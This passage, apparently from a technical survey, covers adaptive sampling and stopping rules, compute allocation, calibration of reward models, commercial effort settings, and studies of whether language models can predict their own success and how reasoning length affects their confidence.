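In practice, the distribution of scores for a new question is unknown. The method of Kalayci and colleagues takes a minimum number of samples and uses the scores above the median to estimate how often much better ones would turn up. It then sets the stopping level from the optimistic end of that estimate, because underestimating the chance of a better answer would end sampling before the error could be corrected. An overestimate leads to a few more samples, which correct the estimate.

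Reward models also use very different scales for different prompts, so a raw score of 3 may be excellent for one and poor for another. The method therefore compares each score v with a benchmark κ, its estimate of the 99th percentile of scores for that prompt:

value of an answer = the smaller of 1 and 2eᵛ ÷ (eᵛ + e^κ)

An answer at the benchmark is worth 1, and an answer one point below it is worth 0.54.

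Kalayci and colleagues tested this method on 200 prompts with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and two reward models. They generated 960 answers for each combination and replayed them in 100 random orders. For the more demanding quality targets, the method needed 15% to 35% fewer samples than a fixed N that reached the same quality. With equal numbers of samples, it found the better answer in more than 54% of comparisons for most settings of the per-sample penalty, counting each tie as half a win. These gains are modest, and they are measured in the reward model's scores. The search can stop at a wrong answer if the reward model overrates it.

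### Stopping when answers agree

Many systems without a reward model sample several answers and return the most common one, a method called self-consistency. They can stop sampling once one answer is very likely to be the one the model gives most often.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives one of them 70% of the time, but which one is unknown. If one answer is ahead by d samples, the odds that it is the more common one are (0.7/0.3)ᵈ to 1. A lead of three gives 93% confidence and a lead of four gives 97%. A system that requires at least 95% confidence therefore samples until one answer leads by four, which takes about nine samples on average. If the model gave the more common answer 90% of the time, a lead of two would be enough.

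With more possible answers, the system has to consider every way of matching the answers it has seen to the places in the model's ranking. The number of ways grows factorially. Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, reduce the work by tracking only three counts: the leading answer, the runner-up, and everything else together. If p₁ and p₂ are the true frequencies of the two most common answers and 1 − δ is the required confidence, the expected number of samples is approximately

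ln(1/δ) ÷ [(p₁ − p₂) × ln(p₁/p₂)]

They prove that this is as good as the exact calculation as the required confidence approaches 100%. In a simulation with eight possible answers, where the two most common had frequencies of 50% and 20%, the formula gives 17 samples for 99% confidence. The three-count rule and the exact calculation both took 18.1. Adaptive self-consistency, an earlier rule that assumes nothing about the frequencies, took 44.

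The new rule requires a rough estimate of how lopsided the answers will be, which can come from the model's answers to earlier questions. Huang, Ma and Zhou tested the rule on a set of common-sense questions, using only those earlier answers for the estimate. With Llama 3.1 405B and a 99% confidence target, the new rule used 9.1 samples and the earlier rule used 12.0. The new rule identified the model's most common answer 98.6% of the time, slightly below the target, and its accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for the earlier rule.

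With a 95% target, the rule stopped after one sample for two other models. This was reasonable, since in the record a single answer from these models matched their most common answer at least 95% of the time. With Qwen 2.5 72B, taking about four more samples raised accuracy only from 86.3% to 87.2%.

Agreement among attempts shows which answer a model tends to give, but that answer may be wrong. With its stricter settings, the earlier rule found Qwen's most common answer essentially every time, yet only 87.6% of those answers were correct. On the remaining questions, more sampling could only increase the system's confidence in a wrong answer. Suppose a model fails to convert minutes into hours in 60% of its attempts at a problem and gets the right answer in the other 40%. One attempt is right 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time, and a majority of 25 is right 15% of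 the time. If a system reported its confidence that it had found the most common answer as its confidence that the answer was correct, it would become more overconfident as it took more samples.

Huang, Ma and Zhou found that the correct answer was one of the two most common answers 93.3% of the time, so a good way of choosing between the two would help more than collecting more votes. They leave open how to handle questions on which the most common answer is wrong.

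### Which questions deserve more attempts

A company that runs thousands of questions through a model also has to decide how to divide its computing budget among them. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024), an early and influential paper, found that the best way to use extra computation depended on the question's difficulty. Choosing the method by difficulty used test-time compute more than four times as efficiently as best-of-N did. On problems a small model could sometimes solve, extra computation let it beat a model 14 times its size that used the same total computation.

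*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared well-known strategies for using test-time compute on eight open models, generating more than 30 billion tokens. No strategy was best in every case, and the right choice depended on the model, the difficulty of the problem and the amount of compute available.

A natural policy is to give more attempts to the questions the model is least sure about. But a question can be very uncertain without being a good place to spend computation. If p is the chance that one attempt is right and attempts are independent, then after m attempts another one raises the chance of having at least one right answer by

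p × (1 − p)ᵐ

The table applies this to five questions that have each had a few attempts. The third column assumes that the system can recognize a correct answer, for example by running good tests on a program. The last column assumes that it chooses between two possible answers by majority vote.

| Chance that one attempt is right | Uncertainty of one attempt, p(1 − p) | Gain from a fifth attempt, with a reliable checker | Gain from five votes instead of three |
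|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.01 points | 1.9 points |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.6 points | 5.3 points |
| 50% | 0.25 | 3.1 points | 0 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 8.2 points | −4.6 points |
| 5% | 0.05 | 4.1 points | −0.6 points |

The 50% question is the most uncertain, but it is not the best choice for extra attempts in either column. With a reliable checker, the fifth attempt should go to the 20% question, because the 50% question very probably has a right answer among its first four. With voting, the extra attempts should go to the 70% question, because they don't improve accuracy on the 50% question and they reduce it on the 20% question. The best allocation therefore depends as much on how the system picks its final answer as on how difficult the questions are.

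Nguyen (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning*, turns the formula for the gain into an algorithm. It works on a batch of questions with a fixed total number of attempts:

1. Sample K answers to every question.
2. Measure the disagreement H among them. H is the entropy of the votes, scaled so that it is 0 if all the answers match and 1 if they all differ.
3. Convert disagreement into an estimated chance of success, p = e^(−H).
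4. Give the next attempt to the question with the largest p(1 − p)ᵐ, where m is the number of attempts it already has, and repeat until the budget runs out.
5. Take a majority vote on each question, including the answers from the first step.

Given the estimated chances, handing out attempts one at a time in this way gives the highest possible total, because each further attempt at a question adds less than the one before.

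Suppose K is 3. If the three answers to one question all differ, its p is 0.37. If two of the three answers to another question match, its p is 0.56. A fourth attempt is worth 0.093 on the first question and 0.048 on the second, so it goes to the first. A fifth attempt on the first question is worth 0.059, so the first question gets that one too. A sixth would be worth only 0.037, so the next attempt goes to the second question.

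Nguyen's default is K = 2, which makes the procedure much simpler. If a question's two answers match, its estimated p is 1 and it gets no more attempts. The questions whose answers differ share the remaining budget equally. For example, with four questions and a budget of 16 attempts, the first round uses eight. If the answers differ on two of the questions, those two get four more attempts each.

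The estimated chances of success aren't calibrated. Two matching answers don't guarantee success, and on the hardest level of MATH-500, the estimates for a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 47%, although the model got only about 22% right. Nguyen uses the estimates only to rank questions, so they need to separate likelier successes from less likely ones but don't need to be calibrated.

With an average of four attempts per question, the method raised accuracy by a mean of 2.3 points across five models and five benchmarks, compared with splitting the attempts equally. The largest gain was 5.5 points, on grade-school word problems. On MATH-500, the method gave a 7-billion-parameter model an average of 2.5 attempts at each of the easiest problems and 5.6 at each of the hardest. The model's accuracy rose most on the second-hardest level, by 2.4 points. It rose by only 1.3 points on the hardest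 level, where often none of the attempts produced the right answer.

The advantage faded as the budget grew, and with 16 attempts per question the method was not significantly better in any test. By then most of the attempts that could help had already been made. The formula kept sending more attempts to questions with a low chance of success because it values them as if a checker would find the right answer, but the final answer comes from a vote. On the two largest models, adaptive self-consistency did slightly better than the method even with four attempts per question. However, it decides when to stop on each question separately, so Nguyen had to tune its threshold on each benchmark to fit the budget.

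### Scores for partial solutions

A process reward model scores the steps of an unfinished solution. Developers often interpret its score as the probability that the solution will reach a correct final answer. Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, but a system that uses them to decide how many attempts to make needs accurate probabilities.

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, set the number of attempts so that at least one is right with probability C:

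number of attempts = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p), rounded up

To reach a 99% chance of at least one right answer (C = 99%), a question needs two attempts if each has a 90% chance of being right (p = 90%), seven if p = 50%, and 21 if p = 20%. If a process reward model estimates p at 90% when it is actually 20%, the system makes two attempts and has a 36% chance of getting a right answer.

They found errors of this kind in leading process reward models, especially on hard problems and with weaker language models. On AIME, the expected calibration error of one process reward model was 0.51 when it scored solutions by a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Part of the reason is that a process reward model has no information about which language model will finish the solution.

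To recalibrate it, Park and colleagues took 500 training problems, had the language model write several solutions to each, and cut those solutions off after every step. From each cut they generated many continuations and counted how often they ended correctly. They then gave the process reward model a new output layer that predicts the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of this success rate. The training penalty for the prediction r of the 10th percentile, when the measured success rate is p, is

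0.1 × (p − r) if r is too low
0.9 × (r − p) if r is too high

Overestimates are penalized nine times as heavily as underestimates, so the prediction falls below the true rate about 90% of the time. The system uses this low estimate to set the number of attempts. A prediction of the average rate would be too high for many questions, which would then get too few attempts.

After this training, the calibration error on AIME fell from 0.51 to 0.07. Standard corrections, which rescale all scores the same way, mostly failed on AIME because the size of the overestimate varied between problems.

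Park and colleagues then compared the adaptive system with a fixed 64 attempts. With the original scores, the system made about one attempt at almost every question, so it was no more accurate than a single attempt. On MATH-500, Llama 3.1 8B scored 46.7% this way and 64.4% with all 64 attempts. With calibrated scores, it reached 62.2% using 36% of the attempts. Across six language models, the calibrated system made 36% to 77% fewer attempts on MATH-500 than the fixed 64 and lost 0.7 to 2.2 points of accuracy.

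On AIME the savings were at most 9%, because the system classified nearly every problem as needing the maximum. Accuracy rose for some models and fell for others, in the worst case from 26.7% to 18.0%. With only 60 problems, changes of this size may be partly due to chance.

Calibrated scores also helped in beam search, which extends only the highest-scoring partial solutions at each step. Letting the system vary how many partial solutions it kept reduced the number of generations on MATH-500 by 10% to 67%. Accuracy fell by up to about two points for the four ordinary models and rose for the two reasoning models.

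Even with calibrated estimates, the formula for the number of attempts gives the most attempts to nearly hopeless questions, because it sets the same target of a 99% chance of success for every question. If one attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, 64 attempts have only a 6% chance. Divided among three questions with a 20% chance per attempt, those 64 attempts would almost certainly produce right answers to all three. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they may be too optimistic here, and that the system could instead hand such questions to a stronger model or say that it doesn't know.

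### How deployed models set their thinking time

With commercial models, the developer chooses an effort setting and the model decides how much to think about each problem. Anthropic's *Effort* describes five levels for its current Claude models: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Most models default to high, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 default to medium. The setting is "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", so a model on low effort still thinks about a problem that is difficult enough, though less than it would on high.

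Within the chosen effort level, the model adjusts how long it thinks for each request. According to Anthropic, it may skip thinking for a simple query at medium effort, but it always thinks at max effort, with no limit on depth. Developers can also influence this by adding instructions such as "Please think hard before responding", though the effect can depend on the exact wording. There is also a separate, strict limit on output tokens, and the answer may be cut short if the model reaches it while still thinking.

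OpenAI offers similar levels, from none to max, although not every model supports all of them. Its models also use fewer tokens on simple tasks than on complex ones at the same setting. A separate "pro" mode does more work before returning a single answer, and the customer pays for all the tokens used.

Effort settings work somewhat like the penalty per token in the stopping rules for a single chain. Lower effort corresponds to a higher penalty, and the model selects which thinking is still worthwhile. But the levels have no fixed unit, and the same level can produce different amounts of thinking in two versions of a model. Anthropic therefore advises developers to try several levels on their own tasks whenever they change models. For Claude Fable 5.2, it reports that high effort already provides most of the gain in capability, and that max often adds only a little over xhigh.

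Developers can also divide work among models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* recommends GPT-6 Astra for the most demanding work, GPT-6.1 Sol for complex work at a lower cost, and GPT-6 Luna for focused tasks in high volume. The developer names a model in each request. A company that wants to send easy questions to Luna and hard ones to Astra automatically can build its own router, a program that estimates which model a question needs. Anthropic lists routing among the tasks suited to its small model Haiku 5.5. A router faces the same problem as the other methods for dividing effort, since it has to predict how much the larger model would improve the answer. (Whether models can forecast their own success is a separate question.)

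For agents, the effort level affects actions as well as thinking. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that a higher level in this programming tool makes the model read more files, run more checks and get further through a task before it consults the user. At a lower level, the model is more likely to ask the user for missing information than to use tokens finding it. The setting therefore affects both empirical and computational uncertainty.

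### Tokens as a measure of computation

Most experiments on thinking time measure it in tokens, because tokens are easy to count and customers pay for them. But the tokens a user can see may be a small part of the total. OpenAI hides its models' reasoning tokens and charges for them as output. Anthropic shows a summary of the reasoning or nothing, and charges for the full text. In one example in Anthropic's documentation, 312 of 348 output tokens were thinking tokens.

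Token counts also depend on how a model splits up text. Anthropic changed its method with Claude Opus 4.7, and the same text now produces roughly 30% more tokens than on older models. A chain of thought with 10,000 tokens on an old model and 13,000 on a new one might contain the same words. Models also differ in the computation they need for each token. GPT-6 Astra costs more per token than earlier models, but in several of OpenAI's evaluations it cost less per task because it used far fewer tokens.

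Switching off a model's thinking mode doesn't reliably stop it from reasoning in text. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six widely used models on yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions. With thinking disabled, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote explicit reasoning in 99.9% of its answers to open-ended questions. This reasoning appeared in the ordinary answer, so a count of thinking tokens would not include it.

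Length is also a poor guide to how much reasoning a text contains. "Let me think about this" adds tokens without making progress, and one short equation may be the decisive step. Lei and colleagues therefore had another language model judge whether the text before each answer contained an actual inference. People who labelled a sample agreed with the model's judgments 98.8% of the time.

The visible reasoning often improved accuracy. For the five models whose thinking could be switched off completely, strict instructions to give only the answer worked about 40% of the time on open-ended questions, and average accuracy fell by about 15 points. A developer who compares "thinking" with "no thinking" only by using the switch may therefore underestimate how much reasoning helps, because both conditions include some reasoning.

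Lei and colleagues measured only the text that models write. A model also computes internally to produce each token, even in a one-word answer, and larger models generally do more of this computation per token. Token counts are therefore most useful for comparing runs of one model under similar conditions. Comparing different models requires measuring the money, time or energy spent on each task, including attempts the system discards.

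## Whether language models can predict their own success

A system deciding whether to start a task, continue it or hand it to a stronger model needs to forecast its success before the work is complete. Confidence in a finished answer comes too late, because the system has already done the computation. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, found that estimates based on a completed answer took 2.2 to 2.5 times as much computation as forecasts from the question alone.

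Such forecasts are hard to get from a reasoning model. If a developer asks the model for its chance of solving a short problem, it may solve the problem in its hidden reasoning and then report its confidence in that answer instead of a forecast. Researchers can switch the reasoning off, but then the model has to forecast without thinking, and the forecast is about an attempt without thinking. They can also choose tasks that no model could finish by thought alone, such as repairing a large program, which requires opening files and running code.

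### Coding tasks forecast in advance

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) used both approaches. Its first experiment covered 1,140 short Python tasks and models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, with any reasoning switched off. The researchers asked each model for the probability, from 0% to 100%, that it would solve the problem in one attempt. They told it not to solve the problem in that response, and that a later failure would have very serious consequences. Separately, they had the model write the program and tested the result.

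Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. More capable models were generally no better at estimating their success rate or at distinguishing the tasks. Within the Claude family, however, overconfidence fell steadily with capability. More capable Claude models also seemed better at distinguishing the tasks, though most Claude models were worse at this than several Llama and GPT models.

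### A game in which failure costs money

In the second experiment, the model played a software contractor. It received nine contracts in a row, each for one Python task. For each contract it stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one lost $1. The model learned the result of each contract it accepted, and its prompt included everything that had happened so far.

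Barkan and colleagues drew the contracts from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They ran 512 games, one for each possible order of nine solvable and unsolvable tasks, so each contract had a 50% chance of being solvable. (They adjusted the tasks slightly for two models released later.) The average profit is therefore

profit per contract = ½ × (share of solvable tasks accepted − share of unsolvable tasks accepted)

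A perfect forecaster would earn $0.50 per contract, or $4.50 per game. Accepting everything earns nothing on average, and so does declining everything.

GPT-4.1's forecasts and acceptance rate hardly changed as its failures accumulated, and its profit stayed at about zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half of the offers, and its profit rose, although its AUROC did not improve. A model can raise its profit without changing how it ranks the tasks. Under the formula, if it goes from accepting everything to accepting 70% of the solvable tasks and 30% of the unsolvable ones, its profit rises from zero to $0.20 per contract.

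The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract, mostly by accepting fewer offers. But every model remained overconfident. Their average forecasts of success stayed above 50%, although they could complete only half of the tasks.

Barkan and colleagues also asked whether the decisions made sense given the stated probabilities. For each level of profit so far, they looked for the cut-off probability that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These cut-offs correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. At the cut-off p, a rational player is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

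p × (value of gaining $1) = (1 − p) × (harm of losing $1)

A cut-off of 80%, for example, means losing a dollar matters four times as much as gaining one. All the models were risk-averse in this sense. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models made roughly rational choices but earned less because they overestimated their chances of success. The theory of the value of computation predicts this kind of loss for an overconfident system.

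The evidence for rationality is weaker than it sounds. Any set of cut-offs between 0 and 100% gives a utility function in which more money is better, so that part of the test could hardly fail. The data do show consistency, but some of that may come from the format, since each model wrote its probability immediately before its decision. Risk aversion is also not the only possible explanation for the high cut-offs, because a model that treats its own "80%" as about 50% would behave just like a risk-averse model that believed the 80%. Sonnet 3.5 changed its decisions a lot and its stated probabilities only a little, which fits this explanation. If it is correct, part of the problem is how the model reports its chances, and its decisions use better information than its forecasts do.

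### Forecasts during a task

In the third experiment, five OpenAI models and five Claude models tried to fix problems in real software projects, drawn from 499 tasks in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and after every call it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. The researchers could leave reasoning switched on because no model could finish these tasks by reasoning alone.

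All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected forecasts to improve as the models became familiar with each task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' discrimination improved early and then fell below its starting level. They gained confidence quickly on tasks they went on to solve, and more slowly on tasks they went on to fail. Most of the OpenAI models discriminated better as they progressed. Reasoning models did no better than the others, and sometimes worse.

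Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that average confidence moved in the opposite direction in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, and had a separate copy of each model judge the work in progress. The judge could read files but not run code.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average forecast before starting | 70% | 99% | 64% |
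| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| AUROC before starting | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC three quarters of the way through | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.52 |

The rise that Barkan and colleagues observed and the fall in this table both violate the martingale condition, and developers could use past records to correct them. The direction of the drift may depend on which model forecasts and what the prompt suggests. Barkan and colleagues asked the model doing the work to forecast its own success, while Kaddour and colleagues told their judge to consider signs of confusion.

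Correcting the drift wouldn't make these forecasts very useful for deciding when to give up, because confidence fell by similar amounts on successful and failed attempts. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on successes (46 points) than on failures (38 points). The AUROC figures are imprecise because each model had only 22 to 35 successes, but none of them suggests that a model could reliably recognize an attempt that would fail.

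Asking a model to estimate its progress can also lower its success rate. In *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026), agents on a simulated shopping site had to assess their progress before each action. This lowered GPT-5.1's success rate from 42.8% to 36.3% and a DeepSeek model's from 57.4% to 53.5%. In one case, the agent put its progress at 80% because it wrongly counted a colour as already selected. Assessments worked better when they drew on the outcomes of past attempts.

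### Newer models and smaller ones

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested whether more recent models could predict their success at tasks done by typing commands into a computer terminal, such as configuring a server. The three models received only the task description. One of them, GLM-5.2, is among the strongest models with downloadable weights on such tasks, and the other two are small enough to run on a consumer device.

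| Model | Success on the easier benchmark | Overconfidence | Success on the harder benchmark | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 points | 62.3% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 points | 31.5% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 points | 21.6% | 41 points |

The forecasts did respond to difficulty. From the easier benchmark to the harder one, they fell roughly 80% to 90% as much as actual success did, so the error was mostly in the models' estimates of their general ability. Forecasts for single tasks could still be badly wrong. Qwen forecast an 88% chance of setting up a server with token authentication but failed all 32 times. GLM-5.2 also forecast 88% and succeeded 26 times.

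GLM-5.2 is less overconfident partly because it succeeds 73% of the time, so it can't overestimate its success rate by more than 27 points. Its Brier score on the easier benchmark was 0.21, compared with 0.30 to 0.40 for the small models. But forecasting GLM-5.2's actual success rate of 72.8% for every task would have scored 0.20, and doing the same for each small model would have scored about 0.25. A record of past results would therefore have predicted success better than any of the three models' own forecasts.

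Kale tested two leading commercial models from early 2026, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on shorter questions. Their forecasts before answering had an average AUROC of 0.61 for factual questions, 0.61 for mathematics and 0.73 for logic. Their developers have since released stronger models, which may forecast better, but the results of Barkan and colleagues are a reason not to assume that greater ability automatically improves forecasts.

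### Forecasts from a model's internal activations

A model may contain more information about its chances of success than it states. To test this, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to predict whether the model will succeed. They train the probe on questions for which they already know the outcome.

Kale compared stated forecasts with probes in five open models. To build a third kind of forecaster, he trained a probe on activations from after the model had answered, when more information was available. He then trained a second probe to predict that probe's output using only activations from before the answer. This table gives the average AUROC for each method.

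| Questions | Stated forecast | Probe before answering | Probe trained to anticipate the later one | Probe after answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Logic | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

Probes beat stated forecasts in every subject, but the gap was smallest in mathematics, where the answer depends most on computation that the model hasn't done yet. Probes also had much lower calibration error on factual and logic questions. The calibration comparison is a little unfair, because a probe learns the model's usual success rate in training, while the model has to guess it. Knowing that rate doesn't improve AUROC, so the better discrimination must come from the activations. The anticipating probe worked on new sets of questions in the same subject but did much worse in other subjects.

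More reasoning seems to make success harder to predict from the question. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) applied probes to GPT-OSS-20B before it wrote anything. As they raised its reasoning effort from low to high, its accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but a simple probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe reached 0.76 at high effort, so the model may still encode some of the information in a form that a simple probe can't detect. But the flexible probe did far worse than the simple one at predicting the model's success rate on another set of problems.

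Some of the information that probes use is in the wording of the question. On programming problems, a probe of a small Qwen model had an AUROC of 0.91, but a classifier given only the words of the problem reached 0.86. The forecasts can still be useful. Lugoloobi and colleagues used probes to choose among several models and matched the accuracy of the best single model on one mathematics benchmark at 70% lower cost.

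Probes have also done well during longer tasks. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) used them to predict which agents would fail. On the shopping site, the AUROC for one small model rose from 0.59 after the first round to 0.90 after the third. For another, it was near chance in the early rounds. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026), methods based on agents' internal activations were better at judging their success on command-line, database and Python tasks than methods based on the probabilities of their output tokens. All these agents used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, whose activations outside researchers can't see.

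Developers who can't see a model's activations can look for patterns in its outputs instead. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, asked older models such as GPT-4o to predict missing entries in tables of data. The distribution of a model's predictions was a better guide to how well it would do on a task than the model's rating of its own skill.

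### Knowing that an attempt may fail is not enough

A high chance of failure doesn't show that more computation would help, since the problem may be beyond every available method. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol* *Pays Off*, measured the difference by running gpt-oss-120b on 4,181 competition mathematics problems in four ways:

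| Method | Average tokens | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| One direct attempt | 18,200 | 56.3% |
| Repeated self-correction | 47,600 | 78.5% |
| A team of planner, executor and reviewer | 401,900 | 84.9% |
| Deliberation among several agents | 622,100 | 88.9% |

After the direct attempt, the model saw its own final answer and estimated the chance that it was correct. Yang and colleagues used this estimate to predict whether the direct answer was wrong and which of the other methods would succeed. They report AUROC and AUPRC on a held-out set of 423 problems. AUPRC is roughly the share of flagged problems that are true cases, averaged as the system flags more and more problems. Random flagging gets an AUPRC equal to the share of true cases among all problems.

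| What the estimate had to predict | Share of all problems | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The direct answer is wrong | 43.4% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| It is wrong and another method succeeds | 36.0% | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| The team succeeds after both cheaper methods fail | 8.8% | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| Only deliberation succeeds | 4.2% | 0.76 | 0.10 |

The drop in AUPRC exaggerates the difference because the last two cases are rare. In every row, the estimate does about twice as well as random flagging, or slightly better. But rarity still makes deliberation expensive, because with an AUPRC of 0.10, only about one in ten of the problems flagged for it would need it, and each flagged problem would use over 600,000 tokens.

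This estimate was only about failure, and a model might do better if asked directly which method to use. Yang and colleagues also tested this. When gpt-oss-120b chose a method from the problem text, it solved 73.8% of the problems with an average of 71,300 tokens. It picked a method that used more tokens than necessary on a third of the problems and one that used too few on 18%. Telling it the methods' average token use and showing it examples raised its success rate to 78.3%, but also increased its average token use to 88,600.

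A simpler rule used the model's forecast before answering. If the forecast was at least 70%, the system kept the direct attempt, and otherwise it used self-correction. This solved 78.0% with 45,000 tokens, which compares well with letting the model choose. However, using self-correction on every problem solved 78.5% with 47,600 tokens, so the forecast saved only about 5% of the computation. Yet it was a good forecast, with an AUROC of 0.86 on the problems for which the model gave a usable figure. (Since gpt-oss-120b is a reasoning model, it may have partly solved some of the problems while forecasting.)

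Somebody who knew all the results in advance and chose the successful method that used the least computation could have solved 92.4%. To get closer to that, a system would have to predict both failure and what each method would add, as estimating the value of computation requires.

### Why the forecasts are too high

One possible cause of this overconfidence is that models favour their own work. To test this, Kaddour and colleagues had models judge finished programs written by themselves and by each other. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own programs 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's programs 19 points higher than its own. Both models were overconfident about both sets of programs, so self-preference can't be the main cause.

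Another possible explanation for the overconfidence is that reviewers look for signs that a solution works and are reassured by plausible code. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewers to look for bugs, overconfidence about finished programs fell by 13 to 15 points. For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more on programs that failed, although these differences could be due to chance. For GPT, it fell equally on good and bad programs, and a simple statistical correction to the original estimates gave much better calibration. This explanation also doesn't account for the high forecasts made before any code existed.

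Some models are overconfident partly because they lack feedback. In the contract game, several became less overconfident after seeing their failures, but none became calibrated. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* reports that people lowered their estimates somewhat after doing badly at a task, while chatbots did not.

The way researchers choose tasks may also contribute to this overconfidence. Benchmarks often consist of problems that are unusually hard for current models, so a model whose expectations came from ordinary requests would be too optimistic about them. This reference-class problem would help explain why the models in *Blind Spots* tracked difficulty fairly well but misjudged their overall success rate. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because models in the contract game saw direct evidence of how often they failed and their forecasts were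 still too high.

A model's activations may also contain more information about what people find difficult than about the model's own limits. Lugoloobi and colleagues used the same activations to predict how hard students had found a mathematics problem and how often the model solved it. They predicted student difficulty much better, with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success rate.

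Models may also be poor at turning internal information into a stated figure. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence and actual accuracy varied along nearly perpendicular directions in a model's activations, so a change in one is little help in predicting the other. This could explain why stated forecasts are poor at separating successes from failures, but not why they are too high rather than too low. The internal information may also be limited. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a probe of Gemma 3 27B just before it answered predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of only 0.59.

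This evidence doesn't identify what in a model's training makes its forecasts too high. Barkan et al. and Kaddour et al. compared finished models that differ in many ways at once. To isolate the cause, researchers would have to train versions of one model that differ in a single respect, such as whether training rewards accurate forecasts, and test them on the same tasks.

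## How longer reasoning changes a model's confidence

Once a model has finished a task, it can judge an actual answer instead of forecasting one. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 seem to show that a model's confidence can become more accurate when it reasons for longer, since it has more evidence to go on. They also seem to show that a long chain of reasoning can add arguments for a wrong answer and make the model surer of it.

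### Studies for and against

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. The models answered questions from six datasets and placed their confidence in one of ten ranges, labelled from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. On the factual questions of TriviaQA, the ordinary Qwen2.5 model chose one of the top two ranges more than 80% of the time.

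*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on problems with several solutions, such as finding every timetable that avoids clashes between courses, teachers and rooms. Models that reasoned briefly tended to list a few solutions and express high confidence in the list, while those that reasoned at length found more solutions and expressed less confidence.

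Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found that too much reasoning made models' confidence less well calibrated on statements about climate and health. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, varied how much two commercial models reasoned and found that the effect depended on the benchmark. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that reasoning can make a model stick to its first guess and become more confident without becoming more accurate.

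| Source | Models | Task | Confidence is compared with | Effect of more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen against Qwen2.5 (one of six pairs) | TriviaQA | Whether the answer is right | Calibration error 0.129 → 0.042 |
| Guan and colleagues | Three pairs, such as GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini | Listing all solutions | Share of the solutions found | Calibration error at least 18 points lower |
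| Lacombe and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0 to 384 thinking tokens | Climate statements | Confidence labels chosen by scientists | 6% → 21.3% overconfident |
| Mei and colleagues | o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, low to high effort | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | Whether the answer is right | Calibration error 5.5 points lower |
| Mei and colleagues | The same | Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | Whether the answer is right | Calibration error higher |
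| Hiremath and Hiremath | Llama 3.1 8B, no reasoning to heavy reasoning | 47 trick questions | Whether the answer is right | Overconfidence 49 → 25 points |

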